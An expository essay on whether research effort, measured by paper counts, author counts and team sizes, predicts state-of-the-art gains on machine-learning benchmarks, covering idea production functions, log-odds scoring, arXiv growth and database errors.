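# Do paper and author counts predict gains on machine-learning benchmarks?

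## What it would mean for research effort to predict benchmark gains

In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, a benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare models by score. On ImageNet, for example, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and its score is the percentage it gets right. The state of the art is the best score reported on a benchmark up to a given date. Because the test stays the same while the models change, the state of the art over the years gives a rough record of how fast a field is moving.

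Research effort is the amount of research work done in a field in a given period. Analysts can't observe it directly, so they use proxies. The number of papers, the number of distinct authors, and team size are the easiest to obtain, because databases of scientific papers supply them. If these counts predict gains in the state of the art, a forecaster who saw many new authors enter a field could expect faster gains on its benchmarks.

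Many forecasts already assume a link between research effort and progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up science, puts a growing number of AI researchers into an equation for technological progress. The resulting technology level is about 50 times higher after a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress would likely slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. This may well be right, but they give no measurement to support it.

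### Moore's law and the price of steady progress

Economists have been checking such assumptions for longer. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with technical progress in a range of industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

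In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the yearly percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers. For chips, a doubling every two years is steady growth of 35% a year. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by a skilled worker's wage. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Growth stayed at 35%, so productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

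The well-known figure of 18 depends heavily on whose spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues also tried other counts, and productivity fell in every one, by amounts ranging from 8-fold on the most conservative count to 352-fold for Intel and AMD alone.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts papers because research spending was hard to split by disease. This part of the study is the closest precedent for the work on machine learning. It uses papers, normally an output of research, to measure research effort. Between 1975 and 2006, the yearly number of cancer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, rose 3.5-fold, while the number reporting clinical trials rose 14.1-fold. Research productivity against cancer therefore fell by a factor of 1.2 when measured with all cancer papers and 4.8 when measured with only those reporting trials.

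Some economists reject the idea that ideas are getting scarcer. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents per unit of research input are rising, and that the decline is in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for. Growth divided by research effort is still falling, but what that fall means is a separate question, and an equation is needed to see why.

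### The idea production function

An idea production function links the growth rate of a technology to research effort and to the level the technology has already reached. The version in common use goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it this way:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, crop yield, or the efficiency of a piece of software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same form to AI and defines A as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. I is research effort, in whatever unit the analyst can count. θ is a constant that sets the scale, so counting authors in thousands instead of ones changes only θ.

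λ, the effort elasticity, gives the percentage change in the growth rate when effort rises by 1%. With λ = 1, twice the researchers bring twice the growth rate. With λ = 1/2 they bring about 1.4 times the growth rate, and with λ = 0 they bring no change at all. Economists expect λ to fall below 1 where researchers duplicate each other's work, an effect they call stepping on toes. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless set λ = 1, partly because their division by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits. When they tried λ = 3/4, the yearly decline in productivity for Moore's law shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%.

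β, the difficulty parameter, governs how quickly progress slows, for the same effort, as the technology improves. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). For chips Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, so a doubling of density costs about 13% of the growth rate. For the productivity of the whole American economy they estimate 3.4, and there a doubling would cut growth to roughly a tenth of what it was. Chip research shows one of the steepest falls in productivity in their study and also the mildest difficulty parameter, because effort in that industry grew so fast.

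A useful shortcut follows if the technology and the effort both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On that side I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of the technology. The two have to cancel:

λ · (growth rate of I) = β · (growth rate of A)

Dividing through gives the returns to research:

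r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

Two growth rates are thus enough to estimate r without knowing λ or β. For chips, dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5. For the American economy from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by effort growth of 5.15% and get about 0.27.

People who forecast AI progress care whether r is above or below 1. If AI systems do all the research, effort grows in step with A, and replacing I with A in the equation makes the growth rate θ · A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. Otherwise it stays constant or falls. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, at those values and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, but they note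 that the uncertainty is substantial.

The shortcut yields an r for any two growing series, even unrelated ones. Erdil and colleagues therefore ask for a basic check that the data rule out λ = 0 before anyone relies on an effort measure for prediction. When they ran this check on the American productivity series that Bloom's team had used, the data did not rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.13), so the measured effort may have had no bearing on growth.

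### Why raw scores mislead

This assumes that A is measured on a sensible scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show this with Moore's law in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. In their data, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

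*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives a simpler version with cooks. If they invent one new recipe a year, they add 10% to a stock of ten recipes but only 1% to a stock of a hundred, even though they have not become worse at cooking. The article's answer is that people care about proportional growth because they are used to it, and that sustaining it does take more and more effort. That is a reasonable defence of using proportional growth for transistors, but not for test scores, which cannot grow by 35% a year for long because they stop at 100%.

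A gain of five points also means different things at different heights. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its errors, and one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half of them. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, deal with this by assuming that a score P depends on an underlying technology A through P = A/(1+A). Solved for A, this gives A = P/(1−P), the odds of a right answer. The growth of the technology between two scores is then the change in log(P/(1−P)), the log-odds gain, and it splits into a part for the rise in accuracy and a part for the cut in errors:

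log-odds gain = log(new P / old P) + log(old error / new error)

| Change in score | From higher accuracy | From fewer errors | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 98.5% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

(The logarithms are natural, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.) The five points at the top count for nearly four times as much as the five in the middle. The same is true at the bottom, where going from 5% to 10% also counts for 0.75. Besiroglu and colleagues justify the curve by arguing that the hardest parts of innovation are making initial headway on a problem and then perfecting the solution. They also show that the curve fits the way errors are known to fall as computing grows. It is still an assumption, and a different curve would give different gains and a different β.

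Headline gains in percentage points are hard to interpret without the starting score. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. A 30-point rise is an increase of 1.79 in log-odds if it starts from 10%, but 1.24 if it starts from 35%.

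Log-odds work poorly as a measure near a perfect score. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, and Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, note that models have reached one on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. Just below a perfect score, the scale magnifies noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the half-point gain in the last row of the table is five more correct answers, but it raises log-odds more than the fifty that take a score from 50% to 55%. Scores near the ceiling are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 benchmarks for language models and finds that many quickly stop separating the best models from one another; slides by the EvalEval Coalition (2026) put the number with high or very high saturation at 29. If a study follows such a benchmark until it saturates, measured progress will stall regardless of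 how many people are working on it.

### A field with ten times the authors

Suppose that 100 people publish on a benchmark in the first year and 1,000 do ten years later, with smooth growth in between. The state of the art starts at 50% and gains 0.30 in log-odds every year, reaching about 95% after ten years. The annual gain per author falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, but that fall alone does not show that the other 900 authors contributed nothing.

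That conclusion needs a guess about what would have happened without them. Authors grew at a continuous rate of 0.23 a year and the technology at 0.30, which makes r equal to 1.3. Any λ and β in that ratio reproduce the history exactly, and so does a world in which both are zero and progress simply ticks along by itself. The worlds differ only in what they imply for a field that had stayed at 100 authors throughout:

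| Assumed λ | Implied β | Yearly gain after ten years with 100 authors | Score after ten years with 100 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 83% |
| 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 95% |

If λ is 1, the newcomers kept the gains level as the problems got harder, and without them the yearly gain would have dropped by more than two thirds. If λ is 0, they made no difference. Gain per author falls to a tenth in either case, so falling productivity cannot show whether effort is useful. Similarly, it is hard to tell λ from β statistically when both series grow smoothly. Bloom and colleagues favour models in which added researchers keep gains level as problems get harder. They liken this to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, with researchers running faster and faster to hold growth constant, and warn that a slowdown in research inputs could slow growth.

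### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that research effort predicts benchmark gains can mean four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that effort and gains rise together over time. Douglas and Verstyuk, for example, combine the number of people in AI-related jobs with the stock of computing power and find that the combination roughly tracks papers, patents and benchmark records over long periods. But almost everything in AI has grown, and two growing series will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Douglas and Verstyuk also caution that several decades of yearly observations, each closely tied to the one before, make a small sample.

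Another approach is to compare teams or fields to see whether those with more or better researchers gain more than the rest. Besiroglu and colleagues compare the teams behind 136 computer-vision models, estimating each team's strength from its authors' track records and allowing for the computing power it used. Comparing teams within the same period removes much of the upward trend they share. The result may still not hold for a whole field. A strong team may win by being first to make an advance that a rival would have made a few months later. In that case, hiring for every team at once would improve the state of the art by less than the comparison suggests.

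The causal claim is that adding effort would itself produce larger gains, which in the equation means that λ is above zero. Forecasts about large numbers of AI researchers depend on this claim, but it is the hardest to establish from records. People crowd into a field after something has worked there, so gains can attract authors as well as result from their work. The money that pays for researchers also tends to pay for computers, which makes their effects hard to separate. A clean test would assign researchers to fields at random, which funders are unlikely to do.

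In the last sense, research effort predicts benchmark gains if past effort helps to forecast later gains better than the past trend alone. Testing this requires no view about causes. The test compares a forecast fitted only to past gains with one that also uses earlier author counts, measuring the errors of both on years that neither has seen. Author counts could pass without causing any gains if researchers are good at spotting fields that are about to take off and join them early. They could also fail even if they matter a great deal. In the invented field, the yearly gain never changes, so the trend alone forecasts it perfectly and author counts cannot improve the forecast, even if λ is 1 and newcomers are sustaining all of the gains. The two forecasts differ only when the growth of effort changes, so a forecaster can learn more from a field where recruitment suddenly froze or doubled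 than from another decade of smooth expansion.

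## Counting papers and benchmark results

To test whether research effort predicts benchmark gains, an analyst needs yearly data on both effort and state-of-the-art results in the same field. The easiest measure of effort to collect is a count of papers. To produce one, the analyst chooses a database, decides which papers belong to the field, removes duplicates, and assigns each paper to a year. Careful analysts can make different choices at every step and end up with very different counts.

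If one database always holds half as many papers as another, choosing between them changes only the constant θ. A ratio that changes over time also affects the estimate of r, which depends on how fast effort grows. If the number of papers grows twice as fast as the research effort behind them, the estimate of r is half what it should be.

### Where the papers come from

Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by Elsevier, are subscription databases. Their editors select which journals and conference proceedings to index, which gives a fairly stable record of reviewed work. The databases suit medicine better than machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and usually first post a preprint, a version that no referee has yet approved.

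Most of those preprints go to arXiv, a free server with nearly 3 million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, according to Physics Today. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and scholarly, but they do not referee it. Fields differ in how much of their work they post as preprints. In a 2021–2022 survey cited by the Russian newspaper Взгляд in *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with fewer than 10% of medical researchers. If posting preprints becomes more common in a field, its arXiv count will grow even if its researchers do no more research.

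OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar have the broadest coverage, but their records are patchy. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and Semantic Scholar is a free search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on OpenAlex, could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI papers from 2024. The report attributes the sudden rise in that share to changes in the catalogue's coverage. A worldwide count does not need country data, but if that data can change this much in a year, other parts of the catalogue may change too.

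### Deciding what belongs to a field

Analysts can count arXiv papers by category, such as cs.CV for computer vision. Authors choose the category, but moderators can overrule them. A paper may appear in several categories, so including cross-listings gives a higher count than using only each paper's main category. Keyword searches work in any database, but their results depend on which terms are popular at the time. For example, a search for "computer vision" misses an abstract that mentions only object detection.

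To identify AI papers by topic, Stanford HAI runs every OpenAlex record through the CSO Classifier, a program that compares titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 computer-science topics. It counts about 102,000 English-language AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, with 6.3% growth from 2023 to 2024.

Some analysts define a field by where its papers appear. For *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected identifiers for papers at 13 leading conferences from DBLP, an index of computer-science publications, and looked them up in OpenAlex. They dropped workshop papers, posters and short papers, keeping only papers longer than six pages. That left 106,622 papers from 2000 to mid-2024, less than half the number Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone. Of these, 28,934 are in computer vision and only 7,280 in natural language processing.

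Counting papers by conference is cleaner than searching by keyword, but the count also varies with the conference schedule. Li and colleagues found a dip in their general AI category in 2012 and traced it to conferences that did not take place that year. In vision, two of the three conferences they use, ICCV and ECCV, meet in alternate years. Counting by conference also misses any paper without a registered identifier.

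Counts of AI publications differ widely even between editions of the AI Index. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on unpublished results in machine learning, cites the 2023 edition for almost 500,000 AI publications in 2021. The 2026 edition reports about half that number for 2024. AI research did not halve in those three years, but the index changed how it counts. It switched to OpenAlex in 2025 and now covers English-language papers in computer science.

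The counts also grow at different rates, which matters more. The current AI Index series grew by about 9% a year between 2013 and 2024. Karl and colleagues also cite a count by Krenn and colleagues in which the monthly number of AI papers doubles about every 23 months, growing 44% a year, and passed 4,000 in 2023. Suppose the state of the art in some field gains 0.30 in log-odds every year. The slower series then gives an r of 3.6, which implies that AI systems doing all the research could speed up their own progress. The faster one gives 0.8, which implies that they could not. The two counts cover different years and different sets of papers, so part of the gap may be real, but a forecaster who checks only one won't see that the conclusion depends on the choice of count.

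### Duplicates and dates

The same work may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, often with a separate identifier for each. Nature estimates, Взгляд reports, that the most popular servers will take in more than 900,000 preprints in 2026, a figure that includes papers posted on several servers. Analysts therefore have to match titles and authors to find duplicates, which introduces errors. Merging the versions is usually reasonable. Ruslan Rust, a neurobiologist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues compared about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions and found that the main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases. They looked only at abstracts, and only at preprints that journals had accepted.

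Choosing which date to count by is harder. A paper posted in the autumn may come out at a conference the next summer and in a journal a year after that. Counting by preprint date puts the work close to when people did it, but only for authors who post preprints. Counting by publication date covers everyone but adds a delay that varies from paper to paper. Counts for recent years also keep changing. Of the AI papers that Stanford HAI counts for 2024, about 62,500 are in preprint repositories, and some of them will later move into journals or proceedings. A one-year error hardly matters for a trend over two decades, but it can change whether authors seem to have entered the field before or after an advance.

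### Growth since 2024

Submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, and then doubled again in two years. The figures for 2016, 2024 and 2026 come from arXiv's own notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and the one for 2025 from the Polish broadcaster RMF24 in *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

| September | Submissions | Yearly growth since the row above |
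|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

September 2026 was a record month for submissions, but a single month can mislead. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same period of 2025. Growth is very uneven across fields. The Insider (2026) reports that the server's AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since authors in any field who use a language model can now plausibly file their papers under AI.

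Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author, which is the clearest sign that paper counts no longer track the number of authors. She says that writing speed used to limit how many papers one person could submit, and that AI tools have removed this limit. According to The Insider, the moderators see more "thin" papers on narrow topics, single studies split into several papers, and dense texts written by language models.

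On 1 October 2026 arXiv responded by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. The limit covers every category and includes rejected papers. A co-authored paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of four can still post eight papers a month if its members take turns. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen faster without the cap, but one month is too little to tell.

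The cap is one of several recent rules that affect the count. Since autumn 2025, arXiv has required peer review before it accepts computer-science surveys and position papers, which moderators used to admit at their discretion (The Decoder). In 2026 it began suspending authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model (CERN Courier, 2026). Prachee Avasthi, a critic of the cap, argues in an October 2026 post that the monthly intake now depends on how much time moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. Her complaint is about policy, but it is also a good reason to be careful about using the count to measure effort.

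### What studies of language models and output have measured

The best evidence on how many papers contain text from language models comes from Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) and their colleagues, who looked for shifts in how often certain words appear in 1.1 million papers published or posted between January 2020 and September 2024. This method estimates the share of machine-modified text across a whole field without judging any single paper. The estimated share reached up to 22% in computer science, and up to 9% in mathematics and in the Nature journals. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes a version of the study, also reports higher estimates for short papers, crowded research areas and first authors who post often. That fits the moderators' complaints, though prolific authors may be quicker to adopt any new tool.

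These figures concern how people write, but a forecaster needs to know whether they also publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026). They ran a detector over the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints and dated each author's adoption of a language model to the first month in which the detector flagged one of their abstracts. They compared adopters' output before and after that month with other authors' output. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on the social-science server SSRN. The rise was largest among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv. This makes sense if the models mainly save people the work of writing in a second language.

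Dating adoption by the first flagged abstract can make output seem to rise afterwards even if the language model had no effect. Suppose the detector flags each abstract with a probability of 10%, whoever wrote it. A month with one paper then has a 10% chance of containing a flag, and a month with four papers has a 34% chance. The months before the first flag contain none by definition, so months with few papers are over-represented among them. The months after it are not selected this way, so they tend to have more papers.

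*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) confirms this. In a simulation where productivity is random and language models have no effect, the method still shows a rise. The same pattern appears in real arXiv data when flags are assigned at random, when they depend on a neutral keyword, and when the data end before ChatGPT existed. The review *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) correctly concludes that the design cannot identify a benefit, and that this is not evidence of zero benefit. It also covers another estimate of 15% higher productivity in 2023 and 36% in 2024, and notes that this too infers adoption from the text.

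The growth in papers per author is well documented, but how much of it language models caused has not been measured. It is also unclear whether the extra papers amount to extra research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that publication volume and citations rise with AI use, but measures of novelty do not. One analysis it cites, of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, found that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5%. Researchers who use AI probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so the threefold difference is not an effect of AI alone.

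Some of the new papers contain real advances. RMF24 gives the example of an AI-generated paper with a correct solution to a long-standing mathematical problem, although a mathematician found the write-up little better than provisional. If an AI system did the work, a count of people leaves out that research input. A rise in papers is then partly inflation and partly machine labour, and the paper count doesn't show how much is due to each.

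Paper counts can also understate effort. Karl and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often abandon a method that fails to beat the state of the art, because reviewers are unlikely to accept it. Paper counts omit that work. More attempts should fail as a benchmark gets harder to improve on, so a count would miss the most effort when progress slows. Nobody has measured what share of the work goes unpublished for this reason.

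### Papers with Code

Compiling a benchmark record also takes care, because someone has to find every paper that reports a new best score, copy the score and note its date. For years most analysts relied on Papers with Code for this, a free website that linked papers to their software and ranked reported scores on a leaderboard for each benchmark.

Meta bought Papers with Code in December 2019 and closed it without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to the rival tracker Codesota (*Papers with Code*, 2026). The site's address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Volunteers saved copies of the 9,327 leaderboards, so researchers can still study earlier years, but the data end in 2025.

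Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, who posts as nielz_r, is trying to revive it. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself. He has begun with high-impact papers that he already knows set records. This selection differs from the old one, so joining the two series would create a break in the data. Hugging Face also publishes its own rankings for certain benchmarks, which outsiders can download, as its guide *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains. A ranking of models is enough to find today's best score, but a history also needs the date of each earlier record.

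### How complete the records are

The largest study of these data is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022). They extracted 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks, covering 947 tasks, from a July 2022 copy of Papers with Code. They cleaned up task and metric names by hand and reversed metrics where lower is better.

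Most benchmarks have little history. Of the 3,765, only 1,935 (51%) had results at three or more dates, and only 654 had at least five record scores over at least a year, which Ott and colleagues required to study the shape of progress. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. An analyst who compares the total number of language-processing papers with results on one benchmark is therefore counting many papers by people who never worked on it.

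They then checked how many state-of-the-art results Papers with Code had missed. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers, and 14 reported a result that was state of the art at the time. Scaled up, that implies about 291 such papers, of which Papers with Code had 95, or about a third.

A third is a rough figure because it rests on 14 papers. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true coverage could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Ott and colleagues consider this coverage good enough for broad patterns across thousands of benchmarks, and cite an earlier analysis which found that the papers missing from the site were mostly low-impact. For a single benchmark, the gaps can seriously distort the record of progress. Suppose the state of the art gains 0.30 in log-odds every year for six years,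 and the site misses the records of the third and fourth years. The recorded gains are then 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0, 0.90 and 0.30, which makes steady progress look like two years of stagnation followed by a breakthrough.

### Saturation and bursts

Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories with a clustering algorithm and found three typical shapes. Some benchmarks have several metrics and so several histories. In 460 histories the state of the art climbed fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and then barely moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. They conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and that a large share of benchmarks quickly trend towards saturation.

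Ott and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of a flat curve. Researchers may be stuck, they may have lost interest in the benchmark, or the score may have reached its ceiling. Only the first is evidence about research productivity. The ceiling is hard to locate because wrong labels in the test data can make 100% unattainable. Similarly, the effective bottom of the scale may not be 0%, since guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers.

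Ott and colleagues lacked floors and ceilings for thousands of benchmarks, so they measured each gain as a share of the total rise on that benchmark, from its first result to its last. This makes different metrics comparable, but it changes what counts as a large gain. If a score goes from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, the first step accounts for 82% of the progress and the second for 18%. In log-odds, the second step is slightly larger, at 52% of the total. The measure suits their purpose, which was to map when gains occur. But the shares add up to one on every benchmark, whether the state of the art rose by two points or by forty, so a forecaster cannot use them to measure how much progress a field made.

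The number of benchmarks with any new result peaked in 2020, at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision. From 2019, many benchmarks had no new record. Part of the apparent decline at the end of the data may come from missing results, since results reach the site late.

More papers can also raise the state of the art without any better ideas. Take a test with 1,000 questions and a group of models that would each get 90% right in the long run. Chance alone moves each measured score by about one point in either direction. The best of ten such models will score about 91.5% on average, and the best of a hundred about 92.4%, so ten times as many papers add nearly a point. The real effect is smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions, but Karl and colleagues cite evidence that the problem is real from several Kaggle competitions in which the winners' gains were smaller than the noise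 in the evaluation.

### When a break in the data looks like a change in productivity

Research productivity is the ratio of benchmark gains to research effort, so a break in either series changes it. Suppose the state of the art keeps gaining 0.30 in log-odds a year, and true research effort grows by 10% a year, the rate at which arXiv submissions rose between 2016 and 2024. Productivity then falls by 9% in a year. If an analyst instead measures effort by submissions, and these grow by 51%, as they did in the year to September 2026, productivity appears to fall by 34%, mostly because of a change in how people write papers.

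Benchmark data have added to the same bias. A saturated test records smaller gains than the field is making, and a tracker that stopped in July 2025 records none after that date. Papers multiplied after 2024 while the main record of results disappeared, so a naive ratio of gains to papers for these years would show research productivity collapsing even if research had not changed. It would also pull the estimate of λ towards zero, since effort would seem to surge without any rise in scores.

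Comparing fields over the same years does not remove this distortion, because it affects some fields more than others. Language models changed more of the text in computer science than in mathematics, and cs.AI grew much faster than arXiv as a whole. It is safer to end the series before the break, or to estimate the periods before and after it separately, and in either case to repeat the calculation with a second database. Counting people instead of papers avoids the rise in papers per author, but it requires working out which names belong to the same person.

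Forecasters need a sudden change in research effort to estimate λ, but they can't use the jump in submissions since 2024 for this because it reflects easier writing.

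## Counting authors, team sizes and wages

Analysts can count people instead of papers in several ways, and the results for the same work can differ more than fivefold. Suppose two papers come out in one year. A professor and a student wrote the first, and the same professor wrote the second with three company engineers. An authorship is one person's name on one paper, so the two papers have six authorships and an average team size of 3. The professor appears twice, so there are five unique authors.

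Fractional credit divides each paper equally among its authors. The professor gets half of one paper and a quarter of another, the student gets a half, and each engineer gets a quarter. Wage weighting counts each person once, in proportion to pay. Here the professor earns 1.5 times a reference wage, the student 0.4 times and each engineer 3 times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
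| Papers | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Authorships | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| Authors per paper | 6 ÷ 2 | 3 |
| Unique authors | professor, student, three engineers | 5 |
| Fractional credit | 0.75 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 | 2 |
| Wage-weighted authors | 1.5 + 0.4 + 3 × 3 | 10.9 |

Each paper carries one unit of fractional credit, so the total for a whole field is the same as its paper count. Fractional credit is useful for dividing output among people or countries. None of the measures accounts for how long anyone worked. If the professor spent a week on the second paper and an engineer spent the whole year on it, each still counts as one author.

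A simple identity connects people to papers:

unique authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

In the example, that is 2 × 3 ÷ 1.2 = 5. The growth rate of unique authors is therefore the growth rate of papers, plus that of team size, minus that of papers per author. If papers grow by 10% a year, team size by 2% and papers per author by 5%, then authorships grow by 12% and unique authors by 7%. If the state of the art also improves by 0.30 in log-odds a year, r is 3.0 with papers, 2.5 with authorships and 4.3 with unique authors.

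The analyst must also decide whose papers to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the people on a field's leading projects, can grow far faster than a broad one while the field is young, because it starts from a lower base.

### Telling apart authors who share a name

To count unique authors, a database usually relies on an algorithm that matches names to people and gives each presumed person an identifier. The algorithm can split one person's papers across several identifiers or merge several people under one. If it splits the professor in the example, there are 6 unique authors and 12.4 wage-weighted authors. If it merges the student with an engineer of the same name, there are 4 unique authors.

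Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured both errors in OpenAlex and Dimensions, a similar database. To measure splitting, Porter used the publication records of 30 research institutions, where staff or their colleagues confirm which papers each person wrote. Of the researchers Porter could match, OpenAlex had split 35.1% and Dimensions 19.6%.

The test for lumping relies on ORCID, a register in which researchers maintain their own lists of publications. Porter took people for whom ORCID and one database listed the same number of papers, then checked how many the other database listed. Lumping can only add papers to a profile, so an excess suggests lumping. OpenAlex listed too many papers for 39.2% of the people in its test and too few for 23.3%, compared with 12.9% and 9.9% for Dimensions. OpenAlex also linked 137,947 identifiers to more than 40 institutions each, which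 is implausible for a single career, while Dimensions did so for 4,166.

Porter works at Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, and parts of the design may favour that database. The software that holds the institutional records can search Dimensions for papers, but its documentation does not list OpenAlex as a source. Each half of the ORCID test also starts from people the other database handles well. Still, OpenAlex split more researchers than Dimensions at each of the 30 institutions, and only a large bias in the benchmark could explain the whole gap.

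Scopus appears to do better. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) cites an August 2020 evaluation that found its author profiles 98.3% precise and 90.6% complete. Precision is the share of papers in a profile that belong to the person, and completeness is the share of the person's papers that the profile contains. Porter's figures count affected researchers instead of misplaced papers, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

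An error in a career-long profile does not always affect a yearly count. Someone with a single paper in a year counts once, however many identifiers the database has given them. The 35.1% therefore overstates how much splitting inflates the number of unique authors in a year. A constant error would also have little effect on a trend.

Recent changes in OpenAlex are more worrying for this reason. Porter took researchers whose identifiers had been reliable and followed the works that Dimensions added for them in the year to September 2026. OpenAlex credited 79% of these works to the same researcher. Of the rest, 66% (about one in seven of all the new works) sat under identifiers that OpenAlex had created in or after November 2025. Counts of newcomers to a field would be distorted most, because a spurious identifier makes an established researcher's paper look like a newcomer's first.

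Common names cause the most trouble, and they are more frequent in some countries than in others. Of Porter's 30 institutions, 28 are in mainly English-speaking research systems, so the sample gives little evidence about errors among the many machine-learning authors in China. Reporting authorships next to unique authors is a partial check, because the number of unique authors can't exceed the number of authorships, even when one person is wrongly split into several.

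### Larger teams and changing customs

Author counts have also grown because the average paper has more authors. Among 5,186 Semantic Scholar papers from 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, average team size and number of references both rose between 1983 and 2023. The rise was steeper among 1,422 prominent arXiv papers, which cover only the years since 2012. Early data are sparse, and the search found only 48 papers from NeurIPS, a leading conference founded in 1987. In *Authors per AI Research Paper*, Poleg extends the series to 2025 with OpenAlex data and also finds larger teams than three decades ago.

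One explanation for larger teams is the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they specialise and need more collaborators. Longer reference lists would fit this explanation, since they would suggest that each paper builds on more earlier work. If this explanation is right, larger teams are a sign that research is getting harder.

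Publishing customs may have changed instead. Supervisors may now expect doctoral students to publish more papers, and joining other people's projects is an easy way to do that. Reference lists may also have grown because reviewers now demand more citations. Poleg warns that the number of authors measures neither productivity nor the difficulty of discovery.

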